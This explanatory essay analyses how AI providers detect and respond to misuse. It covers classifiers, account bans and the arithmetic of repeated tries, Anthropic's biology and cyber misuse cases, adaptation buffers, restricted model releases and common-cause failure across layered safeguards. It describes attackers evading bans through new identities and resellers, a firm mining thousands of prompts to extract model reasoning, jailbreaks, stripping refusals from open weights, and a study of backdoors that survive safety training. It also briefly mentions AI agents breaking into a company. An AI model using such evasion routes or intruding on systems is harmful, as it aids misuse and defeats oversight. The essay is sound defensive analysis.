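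Schwartau recommends assuming that computer defences give no protection time, because nobody can say how long a firewall will hold against a new attack. In his network example, detection takes ten seconds, notifying someone takes two minutes, getting that person to a keyboard five, and the repair two, so the attacker has 9 minutes 10 seconds. Schwartau also says that notification sometimes takes as long as 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

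*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) turns the rule into a formal game between an attacker and a defender. It builds on FlipIt, a game in which two players compete for control of a resource such as a server. Each move has a cost, and a player benefits for as long as he holds the resource, but neither player knows for certain who holds it at any moment. Farhang and Grossklags added protection, detection and reaction times and had both players move at regular intervals. The defender has to choose how often to restore the system to a safe state. Resetting more often costs more but shortens the time a hidden attacker stays in control. The paper derives the best interval from the three times and the players' costs and benefits.

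They also looked for real values of those times in a public database of security incidents. Among 150 hacking and malware incidents with an exact discovery time, victims took 198 days on average to discover the attack, and only about a third discovered it within 60 days. Only five records gave an exact time for the theft of data, and those times ranged from two days to two months. Four of the five also gave a usable discovery time, and in all four the thieves had the data before anyone noticed. Most of these organizations had failed Schwartau's test badly. However, the database covers only publicly disclosed breaches, and companies that stop an attack early seldom have anything to disclose, so the figures probably make detection look slower than it is.

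### Failed attempts as alarms

The provider of a hosted AI model can organize its defences in the same order. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company detects suspicious activity, investigates it, identifies who is behind it where the evidence allows, and bans the accounts. In Sandia's terms, a classifier's flag is the first alarm, an investigator's reading of the conversation is the assessment, and the ban is the interruption. The attacker completes his task when he has all the help he needs from the model.

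A classifier detects a question in order to block it, whereas a fence needs a separate sensor to detect an intruder. Each failed attempt to get past a classifier can therefore trigger an alert about the person who made it, so repeated attempts can increase the risk of being caught as well as the chance of success.

Suppose again that a filter lets through one forbidden request in a thousand, so that a thousand unpunished tries give an attacker a 63% chance of getting something through. Now suppose that the provider notices one failed attempt in ten and permanently bans the person responsible. On each try the attacker has a 0.1% chance of success. He has a 9.99% chance of failing and being out of the game, and an 89.91% chance of failing unnoticed, in which case he is back where he started. His chance *q* of ever succeeding must therefore satisfy

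*q* = 0.001 + 0.8991 × *q*,

which gives *q* = 0.001 / 0.1009, or about 1%.

The filter is no better than before, and the monitoring misses nine in ten failed attempts. Together they still limit the attacker's chance of ever succeeding to about 1%, however patient he is, because he gets only about ten tries on average before the monitoring catches him.

The weak assumption is that the attacker is shut out permanently. If he can return under a new identity, he gets about ten more tries, and with a hundred identities he gets about a thousand. His chance of success is then 1 − 0.9901¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, which is about the same as without monitoring. The next table shows how the chance of ever succeeding depends on both the monitoring and the number of identities available.

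| Share of failures caught | One identity | Ten identities | A hundred identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 63% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

An attacker with a hundred identities does better against good monitoring than an attacker with one identity does against poor monitoring. The value of a ban therefore depends largely on how hard it is to get a new identity. Someone can open a hundred accounts in a morning if each takes only an e-mail address and a minute, but few people could obtain even ten if the provider confirms each customer's name and employer. Vetting customers thus makes bans more effective, apart from any attackers it turns away.

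Like the earlier calculation, this one assumes that each try is independent. It also assumes that the provider does not link a new account to the attacker's earlier ones, so a provider that recognizes a returning attacker by his payment details or habits will do better than the table shows.

### Anthropic's misuse cases

Evidence on how this works in practice is scarce because only the providers can see it. The most detailed account so far is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report with the five biological cases. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic withholds the names, countries and techniques. The users were working scientists, and the company does not claim any of them intended harm.

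| Research | What the classifiers did | How long the user worked |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Blocked the grant request and all related exchanges | Not stated |
| Bird flu | Kept the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Several weeks, with thousands of messages |
| Orthopoxviruses (the smallpox family) | Did not block the grant application | About an hour |
| Venom peptides | Left the work largely unimpeded | Not stated |
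| Redesigned toxins | Left the work largely unimpeded | Not stated, but long enough for quarterly progress reports |

The chikungunya case shows how a blocked request can lead investigators to a larger problem. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned at a military institute, would have altered the mosquito-borne virus in ways that might have made it more dangerous. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic's staff investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Blocking the request without investigating it would have left the company unaware of the platform.

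Anthropic then banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks he was developing the platform through new subscriptions under new identities, and his customers kept reaching Claude through partner services that do not retain the content of conversations. He also changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

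So the ban delayed this operator by a few days, roughly in line with the calculation for a hundred identities. The block seems to have had more effect, since Anthropic reports that Claude gave only editorial help afterward. But the researchers may have obtained the refused help from another model, and Anthropic could not see whether they did.

The bird flu case turned out better for the company. The researcher was planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Because classifiers on the stronger models block this subject, all the conversations took place on two older and weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. These models left a way around the classifiers, but they offered less useful help. Anthropic judges that they helped mainly with clerical work on data analysis and study design. The evidence also suggested that the research plan was in its very early phases when the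 company discovered it. By Sandia's standard, this detection may well have been timely, even after several weeks, because most of the work still lay ahead.

The work went much faster in the orthopoxvirus case. One customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, to draft an entire grant application, including the hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic banned this account too, but the customer already had the application.

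In the two cases about venoms and toxins, Anthropic had no blocked requests to follow up, because it had designed its classifiers to keep novices from known weapons, not to stop research on new compounds. The company banned the accounts involved in May 2026 for evading its regional restrictions. It concludes that classifiers cannot tell good intentions from bad in such research, and that it should offer its most powerful biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

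Other cases in the report show how easily a large organization can obtain new identities. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into its own models, according to Anthropic. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Another AI developer sent more than 12,000 test requests to find ones that would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but a few succeeded, and the developer built a larger campaign on those. Both companies were seeking a commercial advantage. A lone attacker could hardly match their efforts, but a state weapons programme probably could.

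Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected. Five serious cases in eight months would be reassuring if it caught them all, but if it caught one in twenty, there were about a hundred, and the report would look the same. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they don't show what ordinary misuse looks like. A separate sweep of one month's activity linked to state institutions that Anthropic considers adversarial found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Detection also limits Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which covers only accounts that somebody noticed and for which Anthropic had enough detail.

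The missing figure is the share of failures caught, which the calculation set at 10%. Guards at physical sites estimate the share of intruders they catch by running exercises in which colleagues play the intruders. A provider could have testers misuse ordinary accounts without warning its investigators, then count how many of those accounts the investigators find.

### Where the mechanism breaks

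Detection depends on someone being able to see how a model is used. Some business customers use Claude under *zero data retention*, an arrangement in which the provider does not keep their conversations. This protects trade secrets and patients' records. A classifier may still block a question as it arrives, as the chikungunya case showed, but investigators cannot then go back through the account's history to see what else the person asked. With open-weight models, no provider monitors the conversations.

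Slow review can make a good alarm much less effective. Suppose the provider in the calculation still catches one failure in ten, but a reviewer takes a day to reach the flagged account, and the attacker makes 200 more tries in that time. Even with a single identity, his chance of success rises from 1% to about 19%. The provider could suspend accounts automatically and have people review them afterwards, but false alarms would then lock out more innocent customers.

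Cybercriminals may need very little time. Anthropic describes hackers, probably linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Members of the same loose group used a stolen access key for Claude for roughly three weeks. A defence that takes weeks to react may still disrupt a years-long research programme, but it is too slow to stop an intrusion that takes hours.

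Some alarms are prompt and correct, but nobody is able to act on them. In February 2014 the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked his own aircraft, told ground control what he had done and flew to Geneva, landing at 6:02 a.m. Farhang and Grossklags recount that the Swiss Air Force could not escort the plane because the air force did not operate before eight on weekdays. Sandia's course for laboratories therefore covers who is authorized to start the response, by what criteria, and how they will pass the order on. Schwartau has seen companies come almost to a standstill during an attack because they had never settled these questions.

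An AI provider also needs to settle what its investigators are authorized to do. An investigator who suspects a large customer on a Friday night must know whether she may cut off its access. The provider's authority is limited to its own service, so it can close an account but can't search a laboratory or question a suspect. Governments can do those things, but they may have little power over an institute in a hostile country. In the terms that guards use, the provider can interrupt an attacker but must rely on others to neutralize him.

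The most serious failure occurs when the attacker finishes before any response can begin. Banning a user cannot make him forget an answer the model has already given. If one answer is all he needs, the safeguard has to detect the misuse and block the answer before the model gives it. Monitoring works better against long projects. Someone who returns for help over several months gives investigators many chances to notice him, and a ban in the second month still denies him the help he would have wanted in the third.

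A banned user keeps what he has already obtained. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why it had failed. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a set of simulation tools that runs offline, without Claude.

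## How delay gives society time to strengthen its defences

Closing an account delays one attacker, but a safeguard can also delay all attackers by postponing the date when a dangerous capability becomes available to anyone who wants it. In the meantime, software companies can repair their products, governments can write rules for firms that sell DNA, and hospitals can stock up on masks. An attacker who gets the capability a year later may be just as determined but find that his plan no longer works.

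Delay can give society time to strengthen its defences even if nobody catches the would-be attacker. But many people outside the AI company have to finish that work in time, without knowing how long they have.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

The best-known argument for using delay in this way is Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Toner accepts most of the usual case for alarm. She agrees that AI may soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon, that some people would certainly try, and that one success could kill thousands or millions. But she rejects the usual conclusion that governments must keep such models out of the wrong hands for good.

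Her reason is that although the cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls steeply once somebody has reached it. Chips improve, researchers find cheaper methods of training, and a latecomer can train a new model on the answers of a stronger one (*distillation*), as Anthropic says Alibaba did using fraudulent Claude accounts.

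Toner therefore separates two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* concerns the best models at any given time, while a *fixed-capability target* concerns one particular ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, whichever model has it. A government can follow the frontier by watching a small number of enormous computing clusters, but to contain a fixed capability it has to watch more and smaller machines every year. Toner estimates that a task often moves from a world-class cluster to a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years. *Open-weight models*, a collection of work on the subject by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that suggests an even shorter lag, with models that fit on consumer graphics chips matching the best models of a year or less before.

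She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could track large stocks and enrichment plants. Later they would have to suspect everyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Inspections would become both more intrusive and less effective. She thinks AI is developing this way, though nuclear technology has not.

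The adaptation buffer is the time between when people can see clearly what attackers will soon be able to do and when that capability is widely available. Developers and governments can lengthen it by delaying the spread of a new capability, for instance by holding back its open release, and Toner approves of limited measures of this kind. Researchers can also lengthen it by making better forecasts, so that the buffer starts earlier. She praises AI companies for running uplift trials on biological weapons, because if a trial finds that a model is close to giving dangerous help, everyone else knows to start preparing. She thinks the buffer for AI that can help novices make known pathogens had already started by 2025, since OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to do so.

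Her examples of how to use the time go well beyond using AI to defend against AI. In cybersecurity, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new capabilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. In biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against whole families of viruses. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

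Toner also acknowledges that the plan could fail. If AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical upheaval, she does not "particularly like our chances". Even a single threat might leave too short a buffer, or require changes that infrastructure operators can't make in time. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

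That last worry has since become more concrete. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with much-improved cyber abilities. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model used the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training, the stage in which a developer refines an existing model. Z.ai is a large company with a lot of computing power, so an amateur could not necessarily have done the same. But GLM-5.2 was open-weight, so the raw material for the stronger model was already on other people's computers.

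### The case for nonproliferation

Toner was answering *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They warn that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

Their case rests on the balance between offence and defence. Better AI helps both sides, but in some fields it helps attackers more. An engineered virus could spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine, and the operators of critical infrastructure can take years to install the fix for a known flaw. Giving everyone the same AI would not remove this advantage, because attackers can use it right away while defenders need time to put protections in place. If a field favours attackers and one success is enough for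 a catastrophe, the obvious remedy is to keep the AI from them, as governments try to do with the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The paper proposes three sets of measures. Compute security means tracking advanced chips to keep them from rogue actors. Information security means guarding the weights of dangerous models against theft and leaks. AI safeguards are technical measures that make a model less useful to an attacker, such as the filters and refusals in dispute here.

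Toner reads this as a plan to withhold dangerous models indefinitely, and says such a plan would fail and take away much of people's freedom. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues concede in the April 2025 text that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution, and they value it partly because it gives society time to become more resilient. Toner is open to all three sets of measures within a broader strategy. She thinks export controls on chips have no hope of stopping someone with eight processors in a basement, but are a more realistic way to limit who can build the largest clusters. She has also found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders a head start.

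Both sides therefore want delay and better defences. They would disagree about further controls if a capability were about to spread and hospitals and power companies weren't ready. Toner would expect such controls to do more harm than good by then, since they would have to reach ordinary people's computers. Someone who shares the other paper's view of offence and defence might accept even quite intrusive controls, because otherwise attackers would get the capability while defences might still be ten years from ready. Who is right depends a good deal on how fast defences can improve, and some arithmetic makes the question more precise.

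### What a delay is worth

Suppose attackers keep trying at a steady pace and their chance of success falls as defences improve. If they would at first succeed *h* times a month on average, we can model their rate of success after *t* months as *h* × exp(−*t*/θ), where exp is the exponential function. The constant θ (theta) is the number of months it takes for the rate to fall to 37% of its starting value, so a larger θ means slower defenders.

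If attackers have the capability from the first day, the expected number of successes over all time is the area under this curve, which is *h* × θ. If they get it only after a delay of τ (tau) months, and defences improve throughout, they miss the first and most dangerous stretch of the curve. The area that remains is *h* × θ × exp(−τ/θ). The delay has averted the share

1 − exp(−τ/θ)

of all the expected harm. A six-month delay averts 22% of it when θ is 24 months and 63% when θ is 6 months.

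| | 4-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay | 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast defences (θ = 6 months) | 49% | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| Slow defences (θ = 24 months) | 15% | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| Very slow defences (θ = 60 months) | 6% | 10% | 18% | 33% |

Delay prevents more harm where defences are slow, even though the table shows it preventing a smaller share of the expected harm, because the total there is much larger. If attackers would at first succeed once in a hundred months, the expected number of successes without any delay is 0.06 with fast defences and 0.24 with slow ones. Six months of delay reduces these figures by 0.038 and 0.053 respectively, so much more harm still remains where defences are slow.

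All of this assumes that defenders start work as soon as the delay begins. If they wait until attackers have the capability, the whole curve starts six months later, but its area is still *h* × θ, so the delay averts no harm over the long run. People still benefit from six more months without an attack, but just as many attacks follow. If defenders instead work at half speed until attackers have the capability, a six-month delay averts only as much harm as a three-month delay would at full speed. That is 39% of the harm instead of 63% when θ is 6 months, and 12% instead of 22% when θ is 24 months.

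A surmountable safeguard does not stop every attack during the delay. If it prevents a share *b* of successful attacks during the delay, and none afterwards, it averts *b* × (1 − exp(−τ/θ)) of the total harm. The barrier in the earlier worked example prevented 45% of expected successes. Over a six-month delay, it would avert about 10% of the total harm if defences improve slowly and 28% if they improve quickly. These reductions are much smaller than those in the table, but still substantial.

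The smooth curve overstates the value of delay for some defences and understates it for others. A vaccine gives no protection until it exists. If it takes twelve months to develop and then solves the problem, a six-month delay halves the time for which people are exposed, and a twelve-month delay removes the exposure altogether. But delay only postpones the harm from attacks on machines that nobody will ever repair, such as an old pump controller whose manufacturer has closed, because attackers can exploit them whenever the capability arrives.

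### How long the buffer is now

Open-weight models give the most practical measure of when a capability has spread, because users can remove the models' safeguards. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, which combines many tests. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at around three months.

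A model's general capability is only a rough guide to its hacking ability, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from those a technically minded beginner could do to those that need an expert. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts this second comparison less because it rests on fewer tests. The simulated networks also lacked the active defenders of a well-protected company.

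So the buffer in cybersecurity was four to seven months, down from the six to ten months the institute had measured for most of 2025. An assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) likewise found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were close to those of Opus 4.6 and its overall abilities close to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December.

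Other tests suggest that the buffer is shorter. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading US models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. Graphistry also suggested that Z.ai had distilled the model from American ones, but it did not prove this, and Z.ai did not respond to the claim. According to Z.ai's results, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, published in October, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

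These findings can all be correct, because a model may have caught up at finding flaws and still be half a year behind at exploiting them, and developers can tune a model for a well-known public test. Defenders should probably use the shorter estimates for whichever skill worries them most, because an attacker will pick the model that is best at what he needs.

The price of running a model hardly lengthens the buffer. At the companies' advertised rates, a full-length run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model. Safeguards also hardly lengthen the buffer once a model's weights are released. AISI's tests of open models met little resistance. Real attackers don't seem to be waiting for something better either. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source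 AI agents at work in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

### How long defences take

In four to seven months, a government can buy masks and a software company can fix a flaw in its own product, but much of what Toner proposes takes longer.

To fix a software flaw, somebody must confirm that it is real, tell the people who maintain the program, write a repair and test it. Every user then has to install the repair, which Hendrycks and colleagues point out can take years in critical infrastructure. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a similar point from Papadatos, a critic of open release, that a hospital cannot change its tactics as fast as a ransomware gang, which does so in a week.

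Repairs can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in the Firefox browser's public code into working attacks before the updates were released to users. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders' time to patch a flaw of this kind starts running when the fix becomes public, regardless of how far open models lag, and they may have only days.

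Rules take longer to make than repairs. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 included rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. In June 2026, 32 months later, Sam Altman of OpenAI and others were still calling for mandatory screening in an open letter. The screening itself also needs work. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes research from late 2025 in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins so that they kept their function, and most commercial screening programs failed to recognize the new genetic sequences. The Commission wants screening to adapt as design tools improve, and to cover laboratories for hire and desktop DNA printers. RAND warns that safeguards of this sort can take years to build.

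Vaccines fall somewhere in between. The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was a record, and vaccinating most of the world took far longer. Nobody can start developing a vaccine against a particular engineered virus before that virus exists. Delay therefore helps only with preparations that don't depend on knowing the virus, such as building factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, and those take years to bring any benefit.

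With a θ of 24 months, which may be optimistic for hospitals and power companies, a four-month buffer averts about 15% of the expected harm and a seven-month buffer about 25%. Those who side with Hendrycks and colleagues can fairly object that most of the danger remains, though Toner's supporters can reply that money and urgency would lower θ. The restricted release of a model in April 2026 was the first serious test of that reply.

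### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the general public because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a scheme for repairing important software before attackers had anything comparable. The initial partners listed in Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organizations. It said it expected such capabilities to spread before long, and it restricted access to create an adaptation buffer in which defenders could repair software first.

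The choice of partners made sense because a repair to Windows or a widely used browser reaches enormous numbers of people. But it does not fix a control program written for a single water company twenty years ago, and companies like that are the slowest to make repairs.

The model found flaws much faster than people could fix them. By the time of the announcement, it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and browser. Fewer than 1% had been fully fixed when Anthropic published its technical account, according to Mostly Serious, a firm that summarized it. In its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic raised the count to more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, found by the company and about 50 partners. Anthropic wrote that the difficulty was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them.

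The number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much safety has improved, and here the number comes from the company that sells the model. Outside evidence does suggest that the work was real. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Mythos and took it as a sign that AI was finding them at scale. But disclosure comes before repair, and a public, unrepaired flaw may be more dangerous than one nobody knows about.

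Partners in Anthropic's scheme at first agreed to keep their findings confidential, as ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports. A month later, the company let them publish so that people outside the group could act on the findings. When it widened the scheme, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the repaired software to users. It also said the partners' methods needed to spread to millions of organizations. Both changes brought the buffer's benefits closer to the defenders who need them most, but outsiders could do little in the weeks before the changes.

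Measured against rival companies, the head start was very short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying customers on 23 April, sixteen days after the Mythos announcement, and AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen since it began testing. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so attackers did not yet have free access to its abilities. But AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for it, and from then on the delay before attackers could use this level of skill depended partly on how hard such a jailbreak is to find.

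The head start over open-weight models has lasted longer. In June, GLM-5.2 matched models from before Mythos Preview. If Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months applies to GLM-5.3, announced in August, that model matched leading models from January or February, also before Mythos Preview. With the same lag, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear in October or November 2026. AISI cautions that the gap it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat April's jump, so the wait could be longer.

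Z.ai added its own delay. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company held back the model's weights while it did safety work. Axios reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings during that time. By October, Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model for cyber skills. A pause of some weeks at the end of the buffer, when defenders know exactly what is coming, may be worth as much as a pause of the same length at the start. In the exponential model, each extra month prevents the same share of the remaining harm, about 15% with fast defences and 4% with slow ones.

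Restricting a model to a list of fifty partners also keeps a good tool from most of the world's defenders. In July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, to help defend itself. This is a single incident, but it shows a defender getting real use from an openly available model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, which Papadatos calls overstated.

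### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but limited access to its cyber functions, whereas Anthropic had withheld a whole model. OpenAI's approach lets the public use Astra's other functions, and lets the company sell its best product while still giving defenders a head start.

Astra's arrangement is a weaker barrier than Mythos Preview's. Outsiders could not use Mythos Preview without stealing it or borrowing a partner's access. With Astra, they can send as many queries as they like, and only refusals, classifiers and account checks keep them from the restricted functions, so the earlier points about jailbreaks apply to this buffer too. Access also makes copying easier, because a competitor needs a model's answers to distil it. An arrangement like Astra's may therefore shorten the time before an open-weight model catches up, at least in the abilities visible in the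 public version.

It is too early to say what defenders have gained from Astra. They had used Mythos Preview for more than six weeks when Anthropic published its count of ten thousand flaws, and most of those flaws had still not been fixed.

### Biology

Many people in the industry expect biology to follow cybersecurity. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that he anticipates a "Mythos moment" for AI and biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that the industry had benefited from seeing this happen in cybersecurity first, and that the sciences would need similar programmes of vetted access. He hopes to build on the procedures pharmaceutical companies already use for dangerous materials. For now, Anthropic's Fable model passes most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8, which the company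 considers safer in those fields.

A buffer in biology would be harder to use because defenders may not notice when it begins. Jasper Götting of SecureBio says that a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically require slow and expensive laboratory experiments. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, adds that nobody can test the whole process, because that would mean having someone build a weapon. Toner's second way of lengthening the buffer, better forecasting, is therefore weakest in the field where a mistake might kill the most people. If nobody recognizes the capability until attackers are using it, defenders will start late and the delay will prevent little harm.

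Governments have been slow to act on the forecasts that did exist. More than a year after Toner judged that the buffer for known pathogens had begun, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense reported that no federal framework yet required American developers to evaluate biological risks before releasing a model. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says that scientists still do not agree on how large the risk is, and that they and policymakers are unprepared for it.

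## How several barriers combine, and how they fail together

Filters, account monitoring and rules for DNA sellers each let some attackers through. An attacker who must get past all three is much less likely to succeed, provided that the barriers do not all fail for the same reason. Even a fairly small overlap between their weaknesses can remove most of the benefit of having several barriers.

### The product rule

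Suppose a provider puts three safeguards in a row and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, then of 10,000 attacks, 1,000 get past the first safeguard, 100 past the second and 10 past the third. Together, the three miss 0.1% of attacks. A single safeguard would have to catch 999 attacks in 1,000 to do as well, and perhaps nobody knows how to build one.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. A single technique that fails 1% of the time is better than any one of the ten but far worse than all ten combined. If the ten always fail on the same occasions, however, their combined failure rate is still 10%, and the single technique is the better choice.

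### Common-cause failure

Most real safeguards fall between these extremes. Suppose that half of each safeguard's misses come from one weakness that all three share. Perhaps the company built them all from the same list of dangerous subjects, and the list has a gap. Attacks that fall into the gap make up 5% of the total and pass all three safeguards. Each safeguard also misses about 5% of attacks for reasons of its own, and those misses rarely coincide. The share of attacks that get through is therefore about

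0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.050125,

or 5%. Of 10,000 attacks, about 501 now succeed instead of 10. That is fifty times as many, although each safeguard would score exactly as well as before in a separate test.

This is a common-cause failure. If each barrier misses a share *q* of attacks, and a fraction β of those misses has a cause that affects every barrier, the barriers together miss at least β × *q* of attacks, however many barriers there are. The table gives the combined miss rate for barriers that each miss 10% of attacks.

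| Misses with a common cause | One safeguard | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 2 | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

If one miss in a hundred has a common cause, three safeguards let through twice as many attacks as the product rule predicts. If half of the misses do, safeguards after the second add almost nothing. The provider would do better to repair the gap in the list or add a different kind of safeguard, even a mediocre one. A fourth safeguard that misses half of all attacks but does not depend on the list cuts the share that get through from 5% to 2.5%, while one that misses only 10% but has the same gap leaves it at 5%.

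To measure how much the safeguards' failures overlap, testers have to try each safeguard on the attacks that the others missed. A classifier that misses 10% of all attacks might miss half of those that got past the model's refusal training, because a request that is hard for one to recognize is often hard for the other. Multiplying the 2.7% of biology prompts that GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse by a classifier's miss rate therefore doesn't give the risk of the whole system. Attacks on the complete set of safeguards, like those OpenAI's outside testers made, are better evidence of that risk.

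Two safeguards can also have fewer misses in common than chance would produce. If each misses 10% of attacks, but never the same ones, together they miss none. A designer who knows where one safeguard is weak can aim for this by building the next to cover that weakness.

### Why safeguards on one model fail together

The safeguards on a hosted model often have a common origin. A company may use the same examples or written policy to train its model to refuse and its classifier to block. The people who write the policy also tend to devise the attacks used to test both, so a threat they did not think of can pass every layer.

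Companies also use AI models to judge other models, both in training and when checking answers before customers see them. If both models were developed from the same original model, the same misleading request may work on both. Companies are still drawn to this arrangement because it is cheap and works well in ordinary cases. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which training with AI feedback succeeded even though the models giving and receiving the feedback had the same starting point.

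Sometimes one safeguard works only if another does. In Anthropic's cases about venoms and redesigned toxins, for example, when the classifiers missed something, the investigators had nothing to follow up. An account monitor triggered only by a classifier's alarm adds little protection against attacks the classifier misses.

Finally, one company runs all the safeguards, so a mistaken setting, a stolen administrator's password or a decision to relax the rules for a large customer can weaken several of them at once. If someone steals or publishes the model's weights, they can run the model without any of the safeguards on the company's servers. The refusals built into the model remain, but they are weak protection. Steph Guerra and her colleagues at RAND found that removing them from several open-weight models was cheap and fairly trivial.

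Experiments also provide some evidence that training methods can share a weakness. Dung and Mai describe work by Hubinger and colleagues on models with a "backdoor", a bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Three standard methods could together fail to remove it: training on human feedback, training on examples of good answers and training against deliberate attacks.

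### Shared failures in alignment research

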